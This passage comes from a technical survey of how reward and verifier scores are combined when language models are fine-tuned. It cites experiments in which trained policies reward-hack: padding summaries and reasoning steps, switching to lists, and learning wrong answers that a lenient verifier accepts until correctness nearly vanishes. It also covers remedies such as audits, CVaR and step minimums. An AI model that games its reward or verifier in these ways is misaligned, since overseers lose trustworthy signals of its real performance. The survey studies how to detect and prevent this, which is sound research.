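The minimum isn't automatically the better choice when errors vary, though. On coding, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as required, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. Taking the minimum of the three would correct some of those oversights, but it would also keep GPT-5.4's mistaken rejections.

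Repeated votes from one judge make the least varied panel. Peng and colleagues tested repeated voting with six judges on a fifth of their benchmark. Most of the gain came within the first three to five votes, because more votes can't correct a judge's consistent mistakes.

### Different seeds and the same hacks

Reward models in an ensemble usually learn from the same human comparisons. In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much variety random seeds can add. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models of each size differed only in their seed, which determined the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times as a reward model, again with different seeds. This let them compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds with ensembles whose members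 differed only in their fine-tuning seeds.

On ordinary test data, all 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate, but they differed much more on the best answers out of many. When two of the largest reward models each chose the best of 64 summaries, they chose the same one 43% of the time if they shared their pretraining and 26% of the time if they didn't. A reward model scored its own choices 2.88 on average. Models with the same pretraining scored those choices 2.63, and models with different pretraining scored them 2.35, so models with the same pretraining shared more of the first model's overestimate.

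The next table shows results for policies trained on the ensembles with PPO. A larger reward model that was not used in training scored the policies. Each row uses the weakest KL penalty for which that size has results. Each cell in the last two columns gives the result for the mean, then for the mean minus the standard deviation.

| Task and size of reward models | One reward model | Different fine-tuning only | Different pretraining |
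|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue, 3 billion | 2.25 | 2.56 / 2.48 | 2.65 / 2.69 |
| Helpful dialogue, 220 million | −0.35 | 0.04 / 0.24 | 1.22 / 0.64 |
| Reddit summaries, 3 billion | 1.73 | 2.36 / 2.17 | 2.37 / 2.40 |
| Reddit summaries, 220 million | −1.78 | −1.31 / −1.19 | −0.82 / −0.96 |

When the rewards were averaged, using models with different pretraining improved the result in every row, although the gain was negligible for the 3-billion-parameter models on summaries. Replacing the mean with the cautious rule helped in four of the eight comparisons and hurt in the other four. The results have no margins of error, so the small differences may be noise, but using varied models seems to have mattered more than combining them cautiously.

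Eisenstein and colleagues describe five reward hacks that even the ensembles with different pretraining did not prevent. The policies wrote more answers as lists, which made up about 8% of the answers in the human data and about 50% after training on the ensemble. Their Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. Their news summaries became shorter and left out more numbers.

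Summary length shows how such an error arises. The human comparisons in the training data slightly favored longer summaries, and every reward model correctly learned this small preference. The policy then wrote summaries far longer than was typical in the data, and all the models extrapolated in the same direction. Changing the random seed changes many details of a reward model, but the patterns shared across the human comparisons stay the same.

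The analysis of these hacks used the ensemble's mean reward. The minimum would probably not have prevented the drift in length, because policies trained on single members drifted towards the same lengths as the policy trained on the ensemble. A cautious rule might have reduced the use of lists somewhat, since only three of the five members led to about 50% lists when used alone, and the other two may have rewarded lists less.

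The larger reward model in the table was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensembles. When Eisenstein's group evaluated with a separate language model instead, they found more reward hacking.

### Errors shared within a GRPO group

In reasoning fine-tuning, one verifier's errors can also be correlated across answers to the same problem. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined 24,998 groups of eight answers to maths problems from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The verifiers were four programs that compare the final answer with the known one, with varying strictness. Within a group, the errors had a correlation of 0.53. By the formula above, a group of eight therefore averages out verifier errors only as well as 1.7 independent answers would.

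The likely reason is that answers to the same problem tend to take the same form. A program that can't parse a certain way of writing a square root will grade it wrongly every time. The correlation was near zero for answers with units or percent signs, but 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. Part of the correlation may arise because some problems are harder than others, an effect Xin does not separate out.

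Errors that all the samples share don't average out over the group the way independent errors at a constant rate do. If a verifier rejects every correct answer to a problem, that problem provides no training signal.

More verifiers of the same kind would add little, because each pair of the four programs disagreed about the sign of at least one advantage in at most 0.83% of groups. Taking their minimum would make grading less accurate, since an answer would pass only if the strictest program accepted it. In a sample of 5,556 human-checked answers, chosen to include disagreements, the strictest program was right 75.9% of the time, compared with 89.5% for a version that ignores differences in spacing and notation.

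### When the verifier accepts wrong answers

A verifier can also accept wrong answers, which training then reinforces. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) built a small experiment to show this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). A half-billion-parameter model had to transform a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the end of the answer, and each prompt contained a hint that would pass this check but was wrong elsewhere.

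Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers (30%), wrong answers the verifier accepts (30%) and answers it rejects (40%). They then ran GRPO for 20 rounds without a KL penalty. Each round used two prompts with eight responses each, so a run used only 320 responses. The table gives percentages of responses to 32 test prompts, averaged over five runs.

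| Model | Accepted | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 69.5 | 30.5 | 39.1 |
| After GRPO | 99.4 | 2.2 | 97.2 |
| GRPO with every accepted response audited | 98.9 | 97.2 | 1.7 |
| GRPO with a quarter of accepted responses audited | 99.5 | 95.2 | 4.4 |

In all five runs, plain GRPO raised the proxy reward almost to its maximum while correctness fell nearly to zero. A second starting mixture gave a similar result.

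It may seem odd that wrong answers won, since the verifier gave them exactly the same reward as correct ones. Moya and colleagues explain this for an idealised version of training with exact gradients and tiny steps. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in parameter space that raise the log-probability of correct, wrongly accepted and rejected answers. If q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, this share grows exactly when

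(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The dot product is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones favour wrongly accepted answers even more. The term with q is never negative. For fixed directions it increases with q, because an answer contributes more to the gradient the more often the policy already gives it.

The result of training therefore depends heavily on what share of the accepted answers are wrong at the start. In a simulation with a much simpler policy, the verifier initially accepted two thirds of the answers. When 10% of those accepted answers were wrong, correctness rose along with the reward. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

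In the language-model experiment, the researchers taught the model the hack in advance and put a hint in every prompt. The result therefore shows how quickly an existing weakness can become dominant, but not how often such a collapse would happen in ordinary training.

Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can detect the problem from the training record, because the prompts, responses and verdicts would be exactly the same if every accepted answer were correct. The same reasoning applies when there are several scorers. A cautious rule avoids this limit only by assuming that disagreement among the scorers is correlated with error, and no one can confirm that assumption from the scores alone.

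Their remedy is to add information through audits, which are trusted judgments of whether an accepted response is really correct. The method works as follows:

1. It audits a random share of the accepted responses.
2. From these audits, it estimates the direction in parameter space that makes wrongly accepted answers more likely.
3. It removes the part of this direction that would change the overall acceptance rate.
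4. It subtracts the rest from the ordinary GRPO update.

Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took about 72 labels per run. A simpler method without the third step reached slightly higher final correctness (98.4% with full auditing and 96.1% with a quarter), although it improved more slowly at first. The labels therefore seem to account for most of the benefit. They were always right here because a program had the correct answers. For a long proof or a research report, an audit would take much more work and could be wrong.

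### What helps when the samples agree and are wrong

Making the scorers more varied helps more than adding similar ones. By the formula, nine scorers with a correlation of 0.20 are more useful than a hundred with a correlation of 0.39. Kohli estimates that lowering the correlation to 0.20 would close about half of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

Using judge models from different companies doesn't lower the correlation between them enough. Judges from the same family were only slightly more correlated than judges from different families (0.44 against 0.39), and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. Human labels were more varied, with ten equivalent to roughly four to six independent ones. It seems more promising to combine scorers that use different information, such as a language model, a person and a program that runs the code, but Kohli leaves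 open whether mixed panels would lower the correlation enough.

Improving the verifier removes the error instead of trying to detect it from disagreement. Reading more kinds of notation can be enough to stop a verifier from rejecting correct answers. Xin also tried choosing the most accurate verifier for each form of answer. This was right 97.1% of the time on the 55.6% of labelled answers that it covered, but Xin used the same labels to choose the verifiers and to test them. To avoid accepting wrong answers, the verifier has to check more of each answer.

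Audits show where a verifier needs improvement, as long as they include answers on which all scorers agree. Labelling only disputed answers would miss every error the scorers share. If 5% of the unanimously accepted answers are wrong, a random sample of 60 of them has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong answer.

Gradient regularisation leaves the scores alone and changes which solutions the policy settles on. Ackermann and colleagues subtract a penalty for a large policy gradient g, so that training maximises

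expected proxy reward − γ · ‖g‖²

where γ sets the strength. Their argument is that hacking often exploits sharp peaks, where a small change to an answer greatly changes its score. If true quality changes gradually between similar answers, such a peak must be an error in the proxy. Penalising large gradients favours flatter regions, where the proxy should be more accurate. To apply the penalty, the algorithm computes the gradient, takes a small trial step along it and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two shows in which direction the gradient grows, and the update moves away from that direction.

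In the run described earlier, in which a small model learned to exploit its judge on grade-school maths, the gradient grew just as the hacking began. With the penalty, the true reward did not collapse. Ackermann's group also report that the penalty worked better than a KL penalty in training on human preferences, and that models were less prone to learning only the required format when a rule scored the maths answers.

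The theory behind gradient regularisation assumes that answers vary continuously, but text is discrete. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that they do not show whether the method prevents convergence to regions that are flat but wrong. A shared preference for longer summaries could be an error of this kind, since the score may rise gradually with length. In the simulations of Moya and colleagues, gradient regularisation did not stop wrongly accepted answers from becoming more common. Once a verifier accepts nearly everything the policy writes, the gradient of the reward is close to zero whether the answers are right or wrong, so the penalty has almost no effect.

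## Repeated verdicts and step scores in reasoning fine-tuning

A program that compares a final answer with the known one gives the same verdict on every run, so the mean, minimum and every quantile of its verdicts are equal, and a variance penalty subtracts nothing. The aggregation rule matters when a language model judges the answers and its verdict can change between runs.

### Five verdicts on the same answer

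Suppose a judge accepts a correct answer 90% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, and its five runs err independently. Each verdict is 0 or 1, so the choice of quantile sets how many runs must accept for the reward to be 1. The minimum requires all five, the second-lowest verdict at least four, and the median at least three. The table shows the average reward under each rule and, for a pair of one correct and one wrong answer, how often each receives the higher reward.

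| Rule | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Gap | Correct one ranks higher | Wrong one ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.900 | 0.200 | 0.700 | 99.1% | 0.12% |
| At least three accept (median) | 0.991 | 0.058 | 0.934 | 93.4% | 0.05% |
| At least four accept (40% quantile) | 0.919 | 0.007 | 0.912 | 91.2% | 0.05% |
| All five accept (minimum) | 0.590 | 0.0003 | 0.590 | 59.0% | 0.01% |

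The minimum cuts false acceptance from 20% to 0.03%, but it also rejects 41% of correct answers, so its gap is smaller than the mean's. It almost never ranks the wrong answer higher, but in 41% of pairs both answers get zero, and the policy can't learn which was better. The two votes in between have the largest gaps, so moderate strictness helps here but maximum strictness doesn't.

How strict the vote should be depends on how often the policy solves the problem. If it succeeds only 2% of the time, 92% of the answers that a single run accepts are wrong. That share falls to 74% if a majority of five runs must accept, 26% if four must, and 3% if all five must, so on a hard problem acceptance is informative only when the vote is strict. If the policy succeeds 90% of the time, fewer than 1% of the answers that pass a majority vote are wrong, and most of the additional answers that a unanimous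 vote would reject are correct. Any single fixed threshold is a compromise between these cases.

### Why repeats can't reverse the judge's preference

All of this concerns random errors. Now suppose the policy finds a wrong answer whose style leads the judge to accept it 95% of the time. Under the mean, the wrong answer scores 0.95 and the correct answer 0.90. Under unanimity, they score 0.77 and 0.59, so the strictest rule more than triples the wrong answer's lead.

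This holds for any number of runs and for any increasing rule, meaning one that never lowers the reward when a rejection turns into an acceptance. Let the judge accept the correct answer with probability p and the exploiting one with a higher probability q. For each run, draw a random number between 0 and 1. The run accepts the correct answer if the number is below p, and the exploiting one if it is below q. Every run that accepts the correct answer then also accepts the exploiting one. An increasing rule f therefore gives the exploiting answer at least as high a reward in every draw, and so on average:

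E[f | exploiting] ≥ E[f | correct]

In practice the runs on the two answers are separate, but this doesn't affect the result because each average depends only on its own answer's runs. The mean, every quantile, the minimum, CVaR and the entropic rule are all increasing, so none of them can reverse the order.

The variance penalty is not always increasing. With five runs, an answer that the judge accepts with probability p gets an expected reward of p − 0.8·λ·p·(1 − p). Comparing this for p and q shows that the order reverses only if

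p + q < 1 − 1/(0.8·λ)

When the judge accepts the two answers at rates of 0.90 and 0.95, no λ makes the rule prefer the answer with fewer acceptances. The rule can prefer that answer, whether or not it is correct, when the judge rejects both answers most of the time.

The proof also fails if the verdicts come from different judges. Suppose each of five judges accepts the correct answer 80% of the time. Four of them accept the exploiting answer 99% of the time, but the fifth accepts it only 10% of the time. The exploiting answer still wins under the mean, by 0.81 to 0.80, but loses under unanimity, by 0.10 to 0.33. This is possible only because the fifth judge accepts the exploiting answer less often than the correct one. Without such a judge, the argument with the random numbers applies again.

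Caution can matter more with graded scores than with binary verdicts, even with a single judge. The probability of acceptance determines a binary verdict's variance, whereas scores from 1 to 10 can vary a lot or a little around the same mean. If a judge gives one answer a 9 half the time and a 4 otherwise, and always gives another answer a 6, the first has the higher mean (6.5) and the second has the higher minimum.

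### Correcting a single verdict for known error rates

Repeated runs are expensive, and a developer who knows how often a verifier errs can use this knowledge with just one verdict per answer. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, assume that the verifier accepts wrong answers at a constant rate ρ₀ and rejects correct ones at a constant rate ρ₁. The average verdict is then

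E[verdict] = (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) · (true reward) + ρ₀

For the judge above, ρ₀ is 0.2 and ρ₁ is 0.1, so the factor is 0.70, the gap in the first row of the table. The paper offers two corrections.

The backward correction solves this equation for the true reward. It subtracts ρ₀ from the verdict and divides by 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁, so an acceptance counts as 1.14 and a rejection as −0.29. The corrected reward then averages exactly 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the error rates are high, the divisor is small and the corrected rewards become very noisy.

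The forward correction needs only ρ₁. It multiplies the gradient term for an accepted answer by ρ₁ and the term for a rejected one by ρ₁ − 1, here +0.1 and −0.9. These weights average to zero for a correct answer and −0.70 for a wrong one, so on average training acts only by making wrong answers less likely.

GRPO's group normalisation would cancel both corrections, because each one replaces two possible rewards with two others in the same order, and both pairs normalise to the same advantages. Cai and colleagues therefore skip this normalisation and use the corrected values directly in the update. When the verifier rejects all eight answers in a group, ordinary GRPO gets no signal, but the forward correction gives each answer −0.9, which adds noise to the update.

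The same cancellation raises the question of what the corrections achieve. In the equation above, the constant ρ₀ does not affect the expected gradient, and the positive factor changes only its length, so with constant error rates, uncorrected verdicts already point training in the right direction on average. The paper acknowledges that adding a constant to the verdict leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but argues that the constant still matters in small batches, with clipped updates and a KL penalty. This fits one of its robustness tests, in which the forward correction worked about equally well when the assumed ρ₁ was somewhat wrong.

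In the main experiment, a program checked the final answers to maths problems, and a small language model called TinyV rechecked a random sample of those it rejected. If the program accepts 300 of 1,000 answers and TinyV overturns 7 of the 70 rejections it rechecks, then about 70 of the 700 rejected answers were correct. The estimate of ρ₁ is then 70/(300 + 70), or 19%. The table shows the average accuracy on six maths benchmarks, in percent.

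| Model | Before training | Program only | Language-model judge only | Program with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The column with appeals shows the effect of taking the maximum of two verdicts, because an answer is accepted if either the program or the language model accepts it. On three of the four models, this did worse than the program alone. The program misses correct answers in unusual notation, but letting a more lenient judge overrule its rejections apparently hurt more than it helped. The language-model judge alone did worse still and left the Llama model less accurate than before training.

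The forward correction gained between 1.4 and 2.4 points over the program alone. It uses the same appeals, but only to estimate ρ₁.

In another test, the simulated verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on the answer's format. A hash of the problem and the response decided which verdicts to flip, so asking again would have returned the same verdict. Uncorrected training lowered average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the backward and forward corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. The drop is surprising, since the verifier accepted at least 55% of correct answers in every format. The corrected runs also dropped the group normalisation, which may account for some of the difference. A run with neither normalisation nor correction would have separated the two effects.

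Correcting for the verifier's average error rate doesn't help against a particular answer that the verifier overrates. With the backward correction, the exploiting answer, which the verifier accepts 95% of the time, gets an average reward of 1.07, more than a correct answer can get.

### Splitting a graded score into thresholds

Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026), in *ODRPO*, deal with judges that score responses from 1 to 10. They first measured how noisy such a judge is. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a 30-billion-parameter model scored every response 16 times. For each prompt, they computed Kendall's W, which is 1 if all 16 runs rank the eight responses identically and 0 if the rankings show no agreement. The median was 0.614, well below the 0.9 they suggest for stable training. For some responses, the scores had a standard deviation of about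 4.5 points.

The low median doesn't necessarily mean the judge is bad. Eight responses from the same model may be almost equally good, and then even small errors reshuffle the ranking. Patel's group also found that the average score depended mostly on the prompt and much less on the response. But GRPO learns only from differences between responses to the same prompt, so errors in comparing those responses are the noise that matters for training.

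Their method replaces a score with yes-or-no questions about whether it is at least 2, at least 3, and so on up to 10. It computes a group advantage for each threshold and takes their weighted sum. "Gini" weights favour higher thresholds and those that about half of the group reaches. "Gini-median" weights also reduce the influence of thresholds below the group's median score.

A small example shows which part of this helps. Four responses deserve scores of 6, 6, 7 and 7, but the judge mistakenly gives the first one a 1. The table shows the advantages, all scaled to a standard deviation of 1.

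| Method | Scored 1 (deserves 6) | Scored 6 | Scored 7 | Scored 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without the slip | −1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| GRPO | −1.71 | +0.30 | +0.70 | +0.70 |
| Thresholds with equal weights | −1.71 | +0.33 | +0.69 | +0.69 |
| Thresholds with Gini weights | −1.69 | +0.19 | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| Thresholds with Gini-median weights | −1.60 | −0.10 | +0.85 | +0.85 |

In plain GRPO, the slip makes the advantage of the other 6-point response positive. Splitting the score into thresholds changes almost nothing by itself. The Gini-median weights restore the correct sign because most of the thresholds between 1 and 6 are well below the median and so receive little weight.

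The Gini-median version discounts unusually low scores but keeps unusually high ones at full weight, which is the opposite of pessimism. If the four responses get 6, 6, 7 and 10, and the 10 should have been a 7, both GRPO and the Gini-median version give the last response an advantage of +1.68. The method may well make training more stable, but it doesn't correct the overly high scores that reward hacking exploits.

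The improvements over GRPO were modest. Patel's group trained two models on general chat prompts and tested them on factual grounding, conversation and instruction following. Gini-median weights raised the average score from 0.469 to 0.481 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.442 to 0.449 for the 4-billion-parameter model. The paper's headline gains of 14.8% and 7.5% are relative improvements on single benchmarks over MaxRL, which did worse than GRPO here. MaxRL divides by the group's mean instead of its standard deviation. None of the benchmarks tests maths or code.

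Patel and colleagues came close to comparing aggregation rules in one experiment. The judge scored each response up to 32 times, and the reward was the most frequent score. With MaxRL, the win rate against the initial model rose from 53.2% with one score to 54.6% with 16, then dipped slightly with 32. With Gini-median weights, it rose from 57.2% with one score to 59.8% with 32. Plain GRPO got 56.9% with one score, so the choice of algorithm made more difference than adding 15 scores to MaxRL. Patel and colleagues could have used the same 16 scores to test the mean against the 20% quantile, but they tried only the most frequent score.

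### Votes from the policy itself

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) can train a policy without known answers or a judge. It samples many answers to a problem, treats the most frequent one as correct, and rewards every response that matches it. Taking more samples identifies the policy's most probable answer more reliably, but it doesn't help determine whether that answer is correct.

Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, object that a majority vote gives no reward to a correct answer that comes second. Their method, DARE, rewards each answer according to its share of the samples, adjusted for the policy's uncertainty. It measures uncertainty by averaging the entropy of the policy's predictions over all tokens of the responses. This average is low when the policy puts most of its probability on one token at each step.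 DARE then divides each answer's count by this uncertainty and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose that 7 of 16 responses end in 12, with an uncertainty of 0.5, and 4 end in 15, with an uncertainty of 0.25. The other five each end in a different answer, with an uncertainty of 0.5. A majority vote gives 12 a reward of 1 and 15 a reward of 0. DARE gives 12 a share of 0.35, 15 a share of 0.40 and each of the others 0.05, so 15 gets the largest share because its uncertainty is lower. DARE also adds a bonus for rare, confident answers and removes answers whose share falls below a threshold.

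DARE uses a whole distribution, but its bonus raises rewards where a pessimistic rule would lower them. It also relies on the policy being more confident when it is right. If the policy is confidently wrong, DARE can promote a mistake that would have lost a majority vote.

DARE raised average accuracy on five reasoning benchmarks by 2.6 points over TTRL for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and by 2.0 points for Qwen3-1.7B. Du and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the distribution-based reward, but they measure this against the model before any training. Against majority voting, the picture is different:

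| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AMC | Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | Qwen3-1.7B, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 15.8 | 47.3 | 24.0 | 52.9 |
| Distribution only | 16.6 | 48.0 | 24.7 | 53.8 |
| Distribution and bonus | 17.2 | 48.1 | 24.3 | 54.9 |
| Distribution and threshold | 17.5 | 49.3 | 25.6 | 54.8 |
| All three (DARE) | 19.8 | 50.2 | 26.3 | 55.7 |

Replacing the vote with the distribution gained less than one point in every column. Most of the remaining gain came from combining the bonus with the threshold, presumably because the threshold removes the rare answers that shouldn't get a bonus. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so even the largest gain there is a little over one problem on average.

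### A stricter average in training

Cai's, Patel's and Du's groups all trained policies, but none compared a lower quantile of repeated verdicts with the mean. In a related experiment on maths and code, *Native Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the ordinary mean with a stricter kind of average. The model writes its reasoning, and the reward depends on the probability the model then assigns to each token of a known reference answer. This method needs no verifier or judge, but it does need a rule for combining the token probabilities into one number.

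Because most tokens of an answer are easy to guess, the arithmetic mean can reward small gains on easy tokens as much as a large gain on a hard one. Suppose an answer has nine easy tokens with a probability of 0.94 each and a hard one with 0.05. Reasoning that lifts the easy tokens to 0.99 raises the mean from 0.851 to 0.896. Reasoning that lifts the hard token to 0.5 also raises it to 0.896, although only this reasoning helps with the difficult part of the answer. The geometric mean multiplies the ten probabilities and takes the tenth root, so one low value pulls it down much further. It starts at 0.70 and rises to 0.73 in the first case and to 0.88 in the second.

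Wang and colleagues trained three models with GRPO on 200,000 general question–answer pairs. Each cell shows percent accuracy with the arithmetic mean, then with the geometric mean.

| Model | GSM8K (maths) | MATH | HumanEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.0 → 46.0 | 10.0 → 9.1 | 57.8 → 61.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 → 57.0 | 19.0 → 20.7 | 66.6 → 68.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0 → 70.3 | 27.8 → 32.2 | 77.8 → 76.3 |

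The geometric mean did better in six of nine cases, and it raised the overall average on the largest model from 50.8 to 54.9. The training curves for the two Llama models favour it more clearly. The reasoning stayed long and varied under the geometric mean, but under the arithmetic mean it quickly became short and repetitive, and a language-model judge consistently gave it low scores. Wang's group attribute this collapse to the easy tokens, because almost empty reasoning can still have a high arithmetic mean.

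However, strictness may not explain the improvement. The paper also tested the product of the probabilities and the sum of their logarithms, both of which rank reasoning in the same order as the geometric mean for a given reference answer. Yet on GSM8K, Mistral-7B reached 57.0% with the geometric mean, 56.7% with the product and only 8.3% with the sum of logarithms. Since the rankings are the same, the difference must come from the spacing between the rewards, which affects the advantages, or from a separate part of the update that trains the model to predict the reference answer. The strength of that part also depends on the rule.

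An ordinary weighted average that gives more weight to the hard tokens beat the geometric mean on GSM8K with all three models, reaching 76.0% on the largest. So a mean can work well if its weights reflect where the reasoning makes a difference. The low probabilities here belong to different tokens of one answer and show which parts the reasoning failed to explain, whereas a low verdict among several on the same answer would be a reason to doubt the reward.

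### Sums and minimums over steps

Process reward models raise the same problem with steps instead of tokens. Suppose a model scores the four steps of a wrong solution 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2, with the mistake in the last step. A correct solution has three steps that score 0.9 each. The wrong solution has the higher sum, 2.8 against 2.7, just because it is longer. If the policy adds six harmless steps that score 0.9 each to the wrong solution, its sum rises to 8.2 and even its mean rises from 0.70 to 0.82, but its minimum stays at 0.2.

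The policy in *Stop Summation* exploited this by learning to write thinking steps without solving the problem. Replacing the sum with the minimum removes the incentive, since an extra step can never raise a minimum. It also changes which steps training discourages. If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9, the minimum from each step onwards is 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9. Training then discourages the bad third step and the two that led to it, but not the fourth.

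However, the minimum becomes harsher with each additional step, as it does with each additional scorer in an ensemble. If the scorer mistakenly gives 5% of good steps a low score, independently of one another, a correct solution gets a low minimum in 14% of cases with three steps and 40% with ten. A policy could raise its reward by merging or omitting steps, so the minimum replaces an incentive to pad with an incentive to be brief, which may be almost as harmful for a long proof.

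The minimum over steps takes each step's score as given. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, apply caution to the step scores themselves. They are concerned with a particular kind of overestimate. Process reward models often learn from the success rate of a strong model, which continues a solution from a given step many times. If a weaker policy then has to finish the solution, it succeeds less often, so the predicted score is too high. For a prediction r and the two success rates, the total error is

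r − q(weak) = [ r − q(strong) ] + [ q(strong) − q(weak) ]

The first bracket is the model's ordinary prediction error, and the second is the gap between the policies.

Their model has several scoring heads on one shared language model. A small additional network, trained on separate data, estimates how reliable each head is for the step in question. The final weights also favour low scores:

weight of head m ∝ (its reliability) · exp(−r_m/β)

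and the step's reward is the weighted average of the heads' scores. Apart from the reliabilities, these are the weights that the adversary chooses in the entropic rule. The difference is that Qiao and colleagues don't add the adversary's cost to the result, so their reward is lower. With equal reliabilities and β at 0.5, this is already enough for the honest answer in the earlier example to beat the exploiting one.

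Without the cost term, the reward can fall when one head's score rises, as it can with the variance penalty. If two equally reliable heads give scores of 0.2 and 0.5, and β is 0.1, the reward is 0.214. If the second score rises to 0.8, that head's weight shrinks so much that the reward falls to 0.201.

Qiao's group tested the method by choosing the best of 16 answers to questions about images, many of them mathematical. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 55.0% with an ordinary process reward model and 56.5% with theirs. Without the preference for low scores, their reward is an average weighted by reliability, and accuracy was 55.7%. The cautious rule thus scored higher than a weighted mean of the same ensemble on all four benchmarks, but by only 0.6 to 1.1 points, about as much as results varied between training runs with different seeds. The experiment selects among finished answers,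 so it doesn't test whether a policy would learn to exploit the cautious scores.

The predictions also became more accurate. The average squared difference between predicted and observed success rates fell from 0.209 to 0.173, and a version of the measure focused on overestimates fell by a larger percentage.

But the method seems less suited to the gap between the policies than to ordinary prediction errors. All the heads learn from the same continuations by the strong model, so nothing makes them disagree about steps from which only a strong model can succeed. If every head predicts 0.8 for a step from which the weaker policy succeeds half the time, the cautious reward is 0.8 for any β. Letting the weaker policy continue from a sample of such steps would measure the gap directly, but would require generating those continuations.

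## Optimising the tail of the policy's own results

Even when a verifier always gives the same answer the same score, the policy's results vary because it samples different answers. Several methods replace the mean of these results with a summary of their lower or upper tail. These methods treat every score as correct, so those that use the lower tail guard against the policy's failures but not against scoring errors.

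### A reliable exploit has no bad tail

Suppose an honest policy solves 70% of its problems, scoring 1 on those and 0 on the rest, while an exploiting policy writes wrong answers in a style that always scores 0.95. The mean already favours the exploiting policy, by 0.95 to 0.70. CVaR at α = 20% averages only the worst fifth of each policy's results, so the honest policy gets 0 and the exploiting policy still gets 0.95. Caution about results therefore increases the exploit's lead from 0.25 to 0.95, because it penalises the risk of failure in honest attempts at hard problems, which a reliable exploit avoids.

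Optimising CVaR can discourage an unreliable exploit. If the exploit scores 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, and an honest answer always scores 0.8, the exploit has the higher mean (0.9 against 0.8) but the honest answer has the higher CVaR (0.8 against 0.5). Optimising the lower tail therefore helps only against exploits that the scorer sometimes catches, and the policy can still learn to make its exploit more reliable.

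### The CVaR policy gradient

We can write the CVaR of a result R as a maximum over a threshold η:

CVaR = max over η of { η − (1/α) · E[ max(η − R, 0) ] }

Raising η by a small amount gains that amount and costs 1/α times the same amount for the share of results below η. The two balance when that share is α, so the best η is the α-quantile of the results, q. At the maximum, a small change in η has no effect, so we can hold η at q when we differentiate with respect to the policy's parameters. This gives

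∇CVaR = (1/α) · E[ min(R − q, 0) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

This is the ordinary policy gradient with every reward capped at q, q as the baseline, and the result multiplied by 1/α. Suppose ten responses score 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and seven higher values, and α is 0.3. The third-lowest score, 0.6, is q. Before multiplying by 1/α, the two worst responses get weights of −0.5 and −0.3 and the other eight get zero. The update makes the two worst less likely, and the freed probability goes to the others regardless of whether they scored 0.65 or 0.95.

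The cap offers a little protection against extreme scores. While q is below 8, an answer with a spurious score of 20 gains no more than a good answer with a score of 8. But always writing the answer that scores 20 still gives the highest CVaR, so the cap may slow the exploit's spread without removing the incentive.

### Fewer toxic continuations

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, use a simpler version of this gradient. They keep the responses with the lowest returns from each batch and run PPO on those alone. A policy trained only on the lowest-return responses from the start might never learn what a good response looks like, so they begin with the whole batch and gradually reduce the share they keep to α.

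The batch contains many prompts, so its lowest returns come partly from unlucky samples and partly from difficult prompts. In one task, the policy has to finish a film review in a positive tone, and some of the reviews begin by calling the film awful. In the other two, it has to continue online text, some of it toxic, in a harmless way. The table gives GPT-2 policies' average scores on the worst prompts. A higher score means the text is more positive or less toxic.

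| Task | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Jigsaw comments | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The film result varied a lot over three training seeds, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51, while those for toxicity were below 0.08. With GPT-J, a model of 6 billion parameters, the film score rose from −1.51 to −1.11 in a single run. The higher scores came with slightly less natural text. On film reviews, GPT-2's perplexity (a measure of how poorly the model predicts real positive reviews) rose from 44.3 to 47.4, and lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised both the reward and the perplexity.

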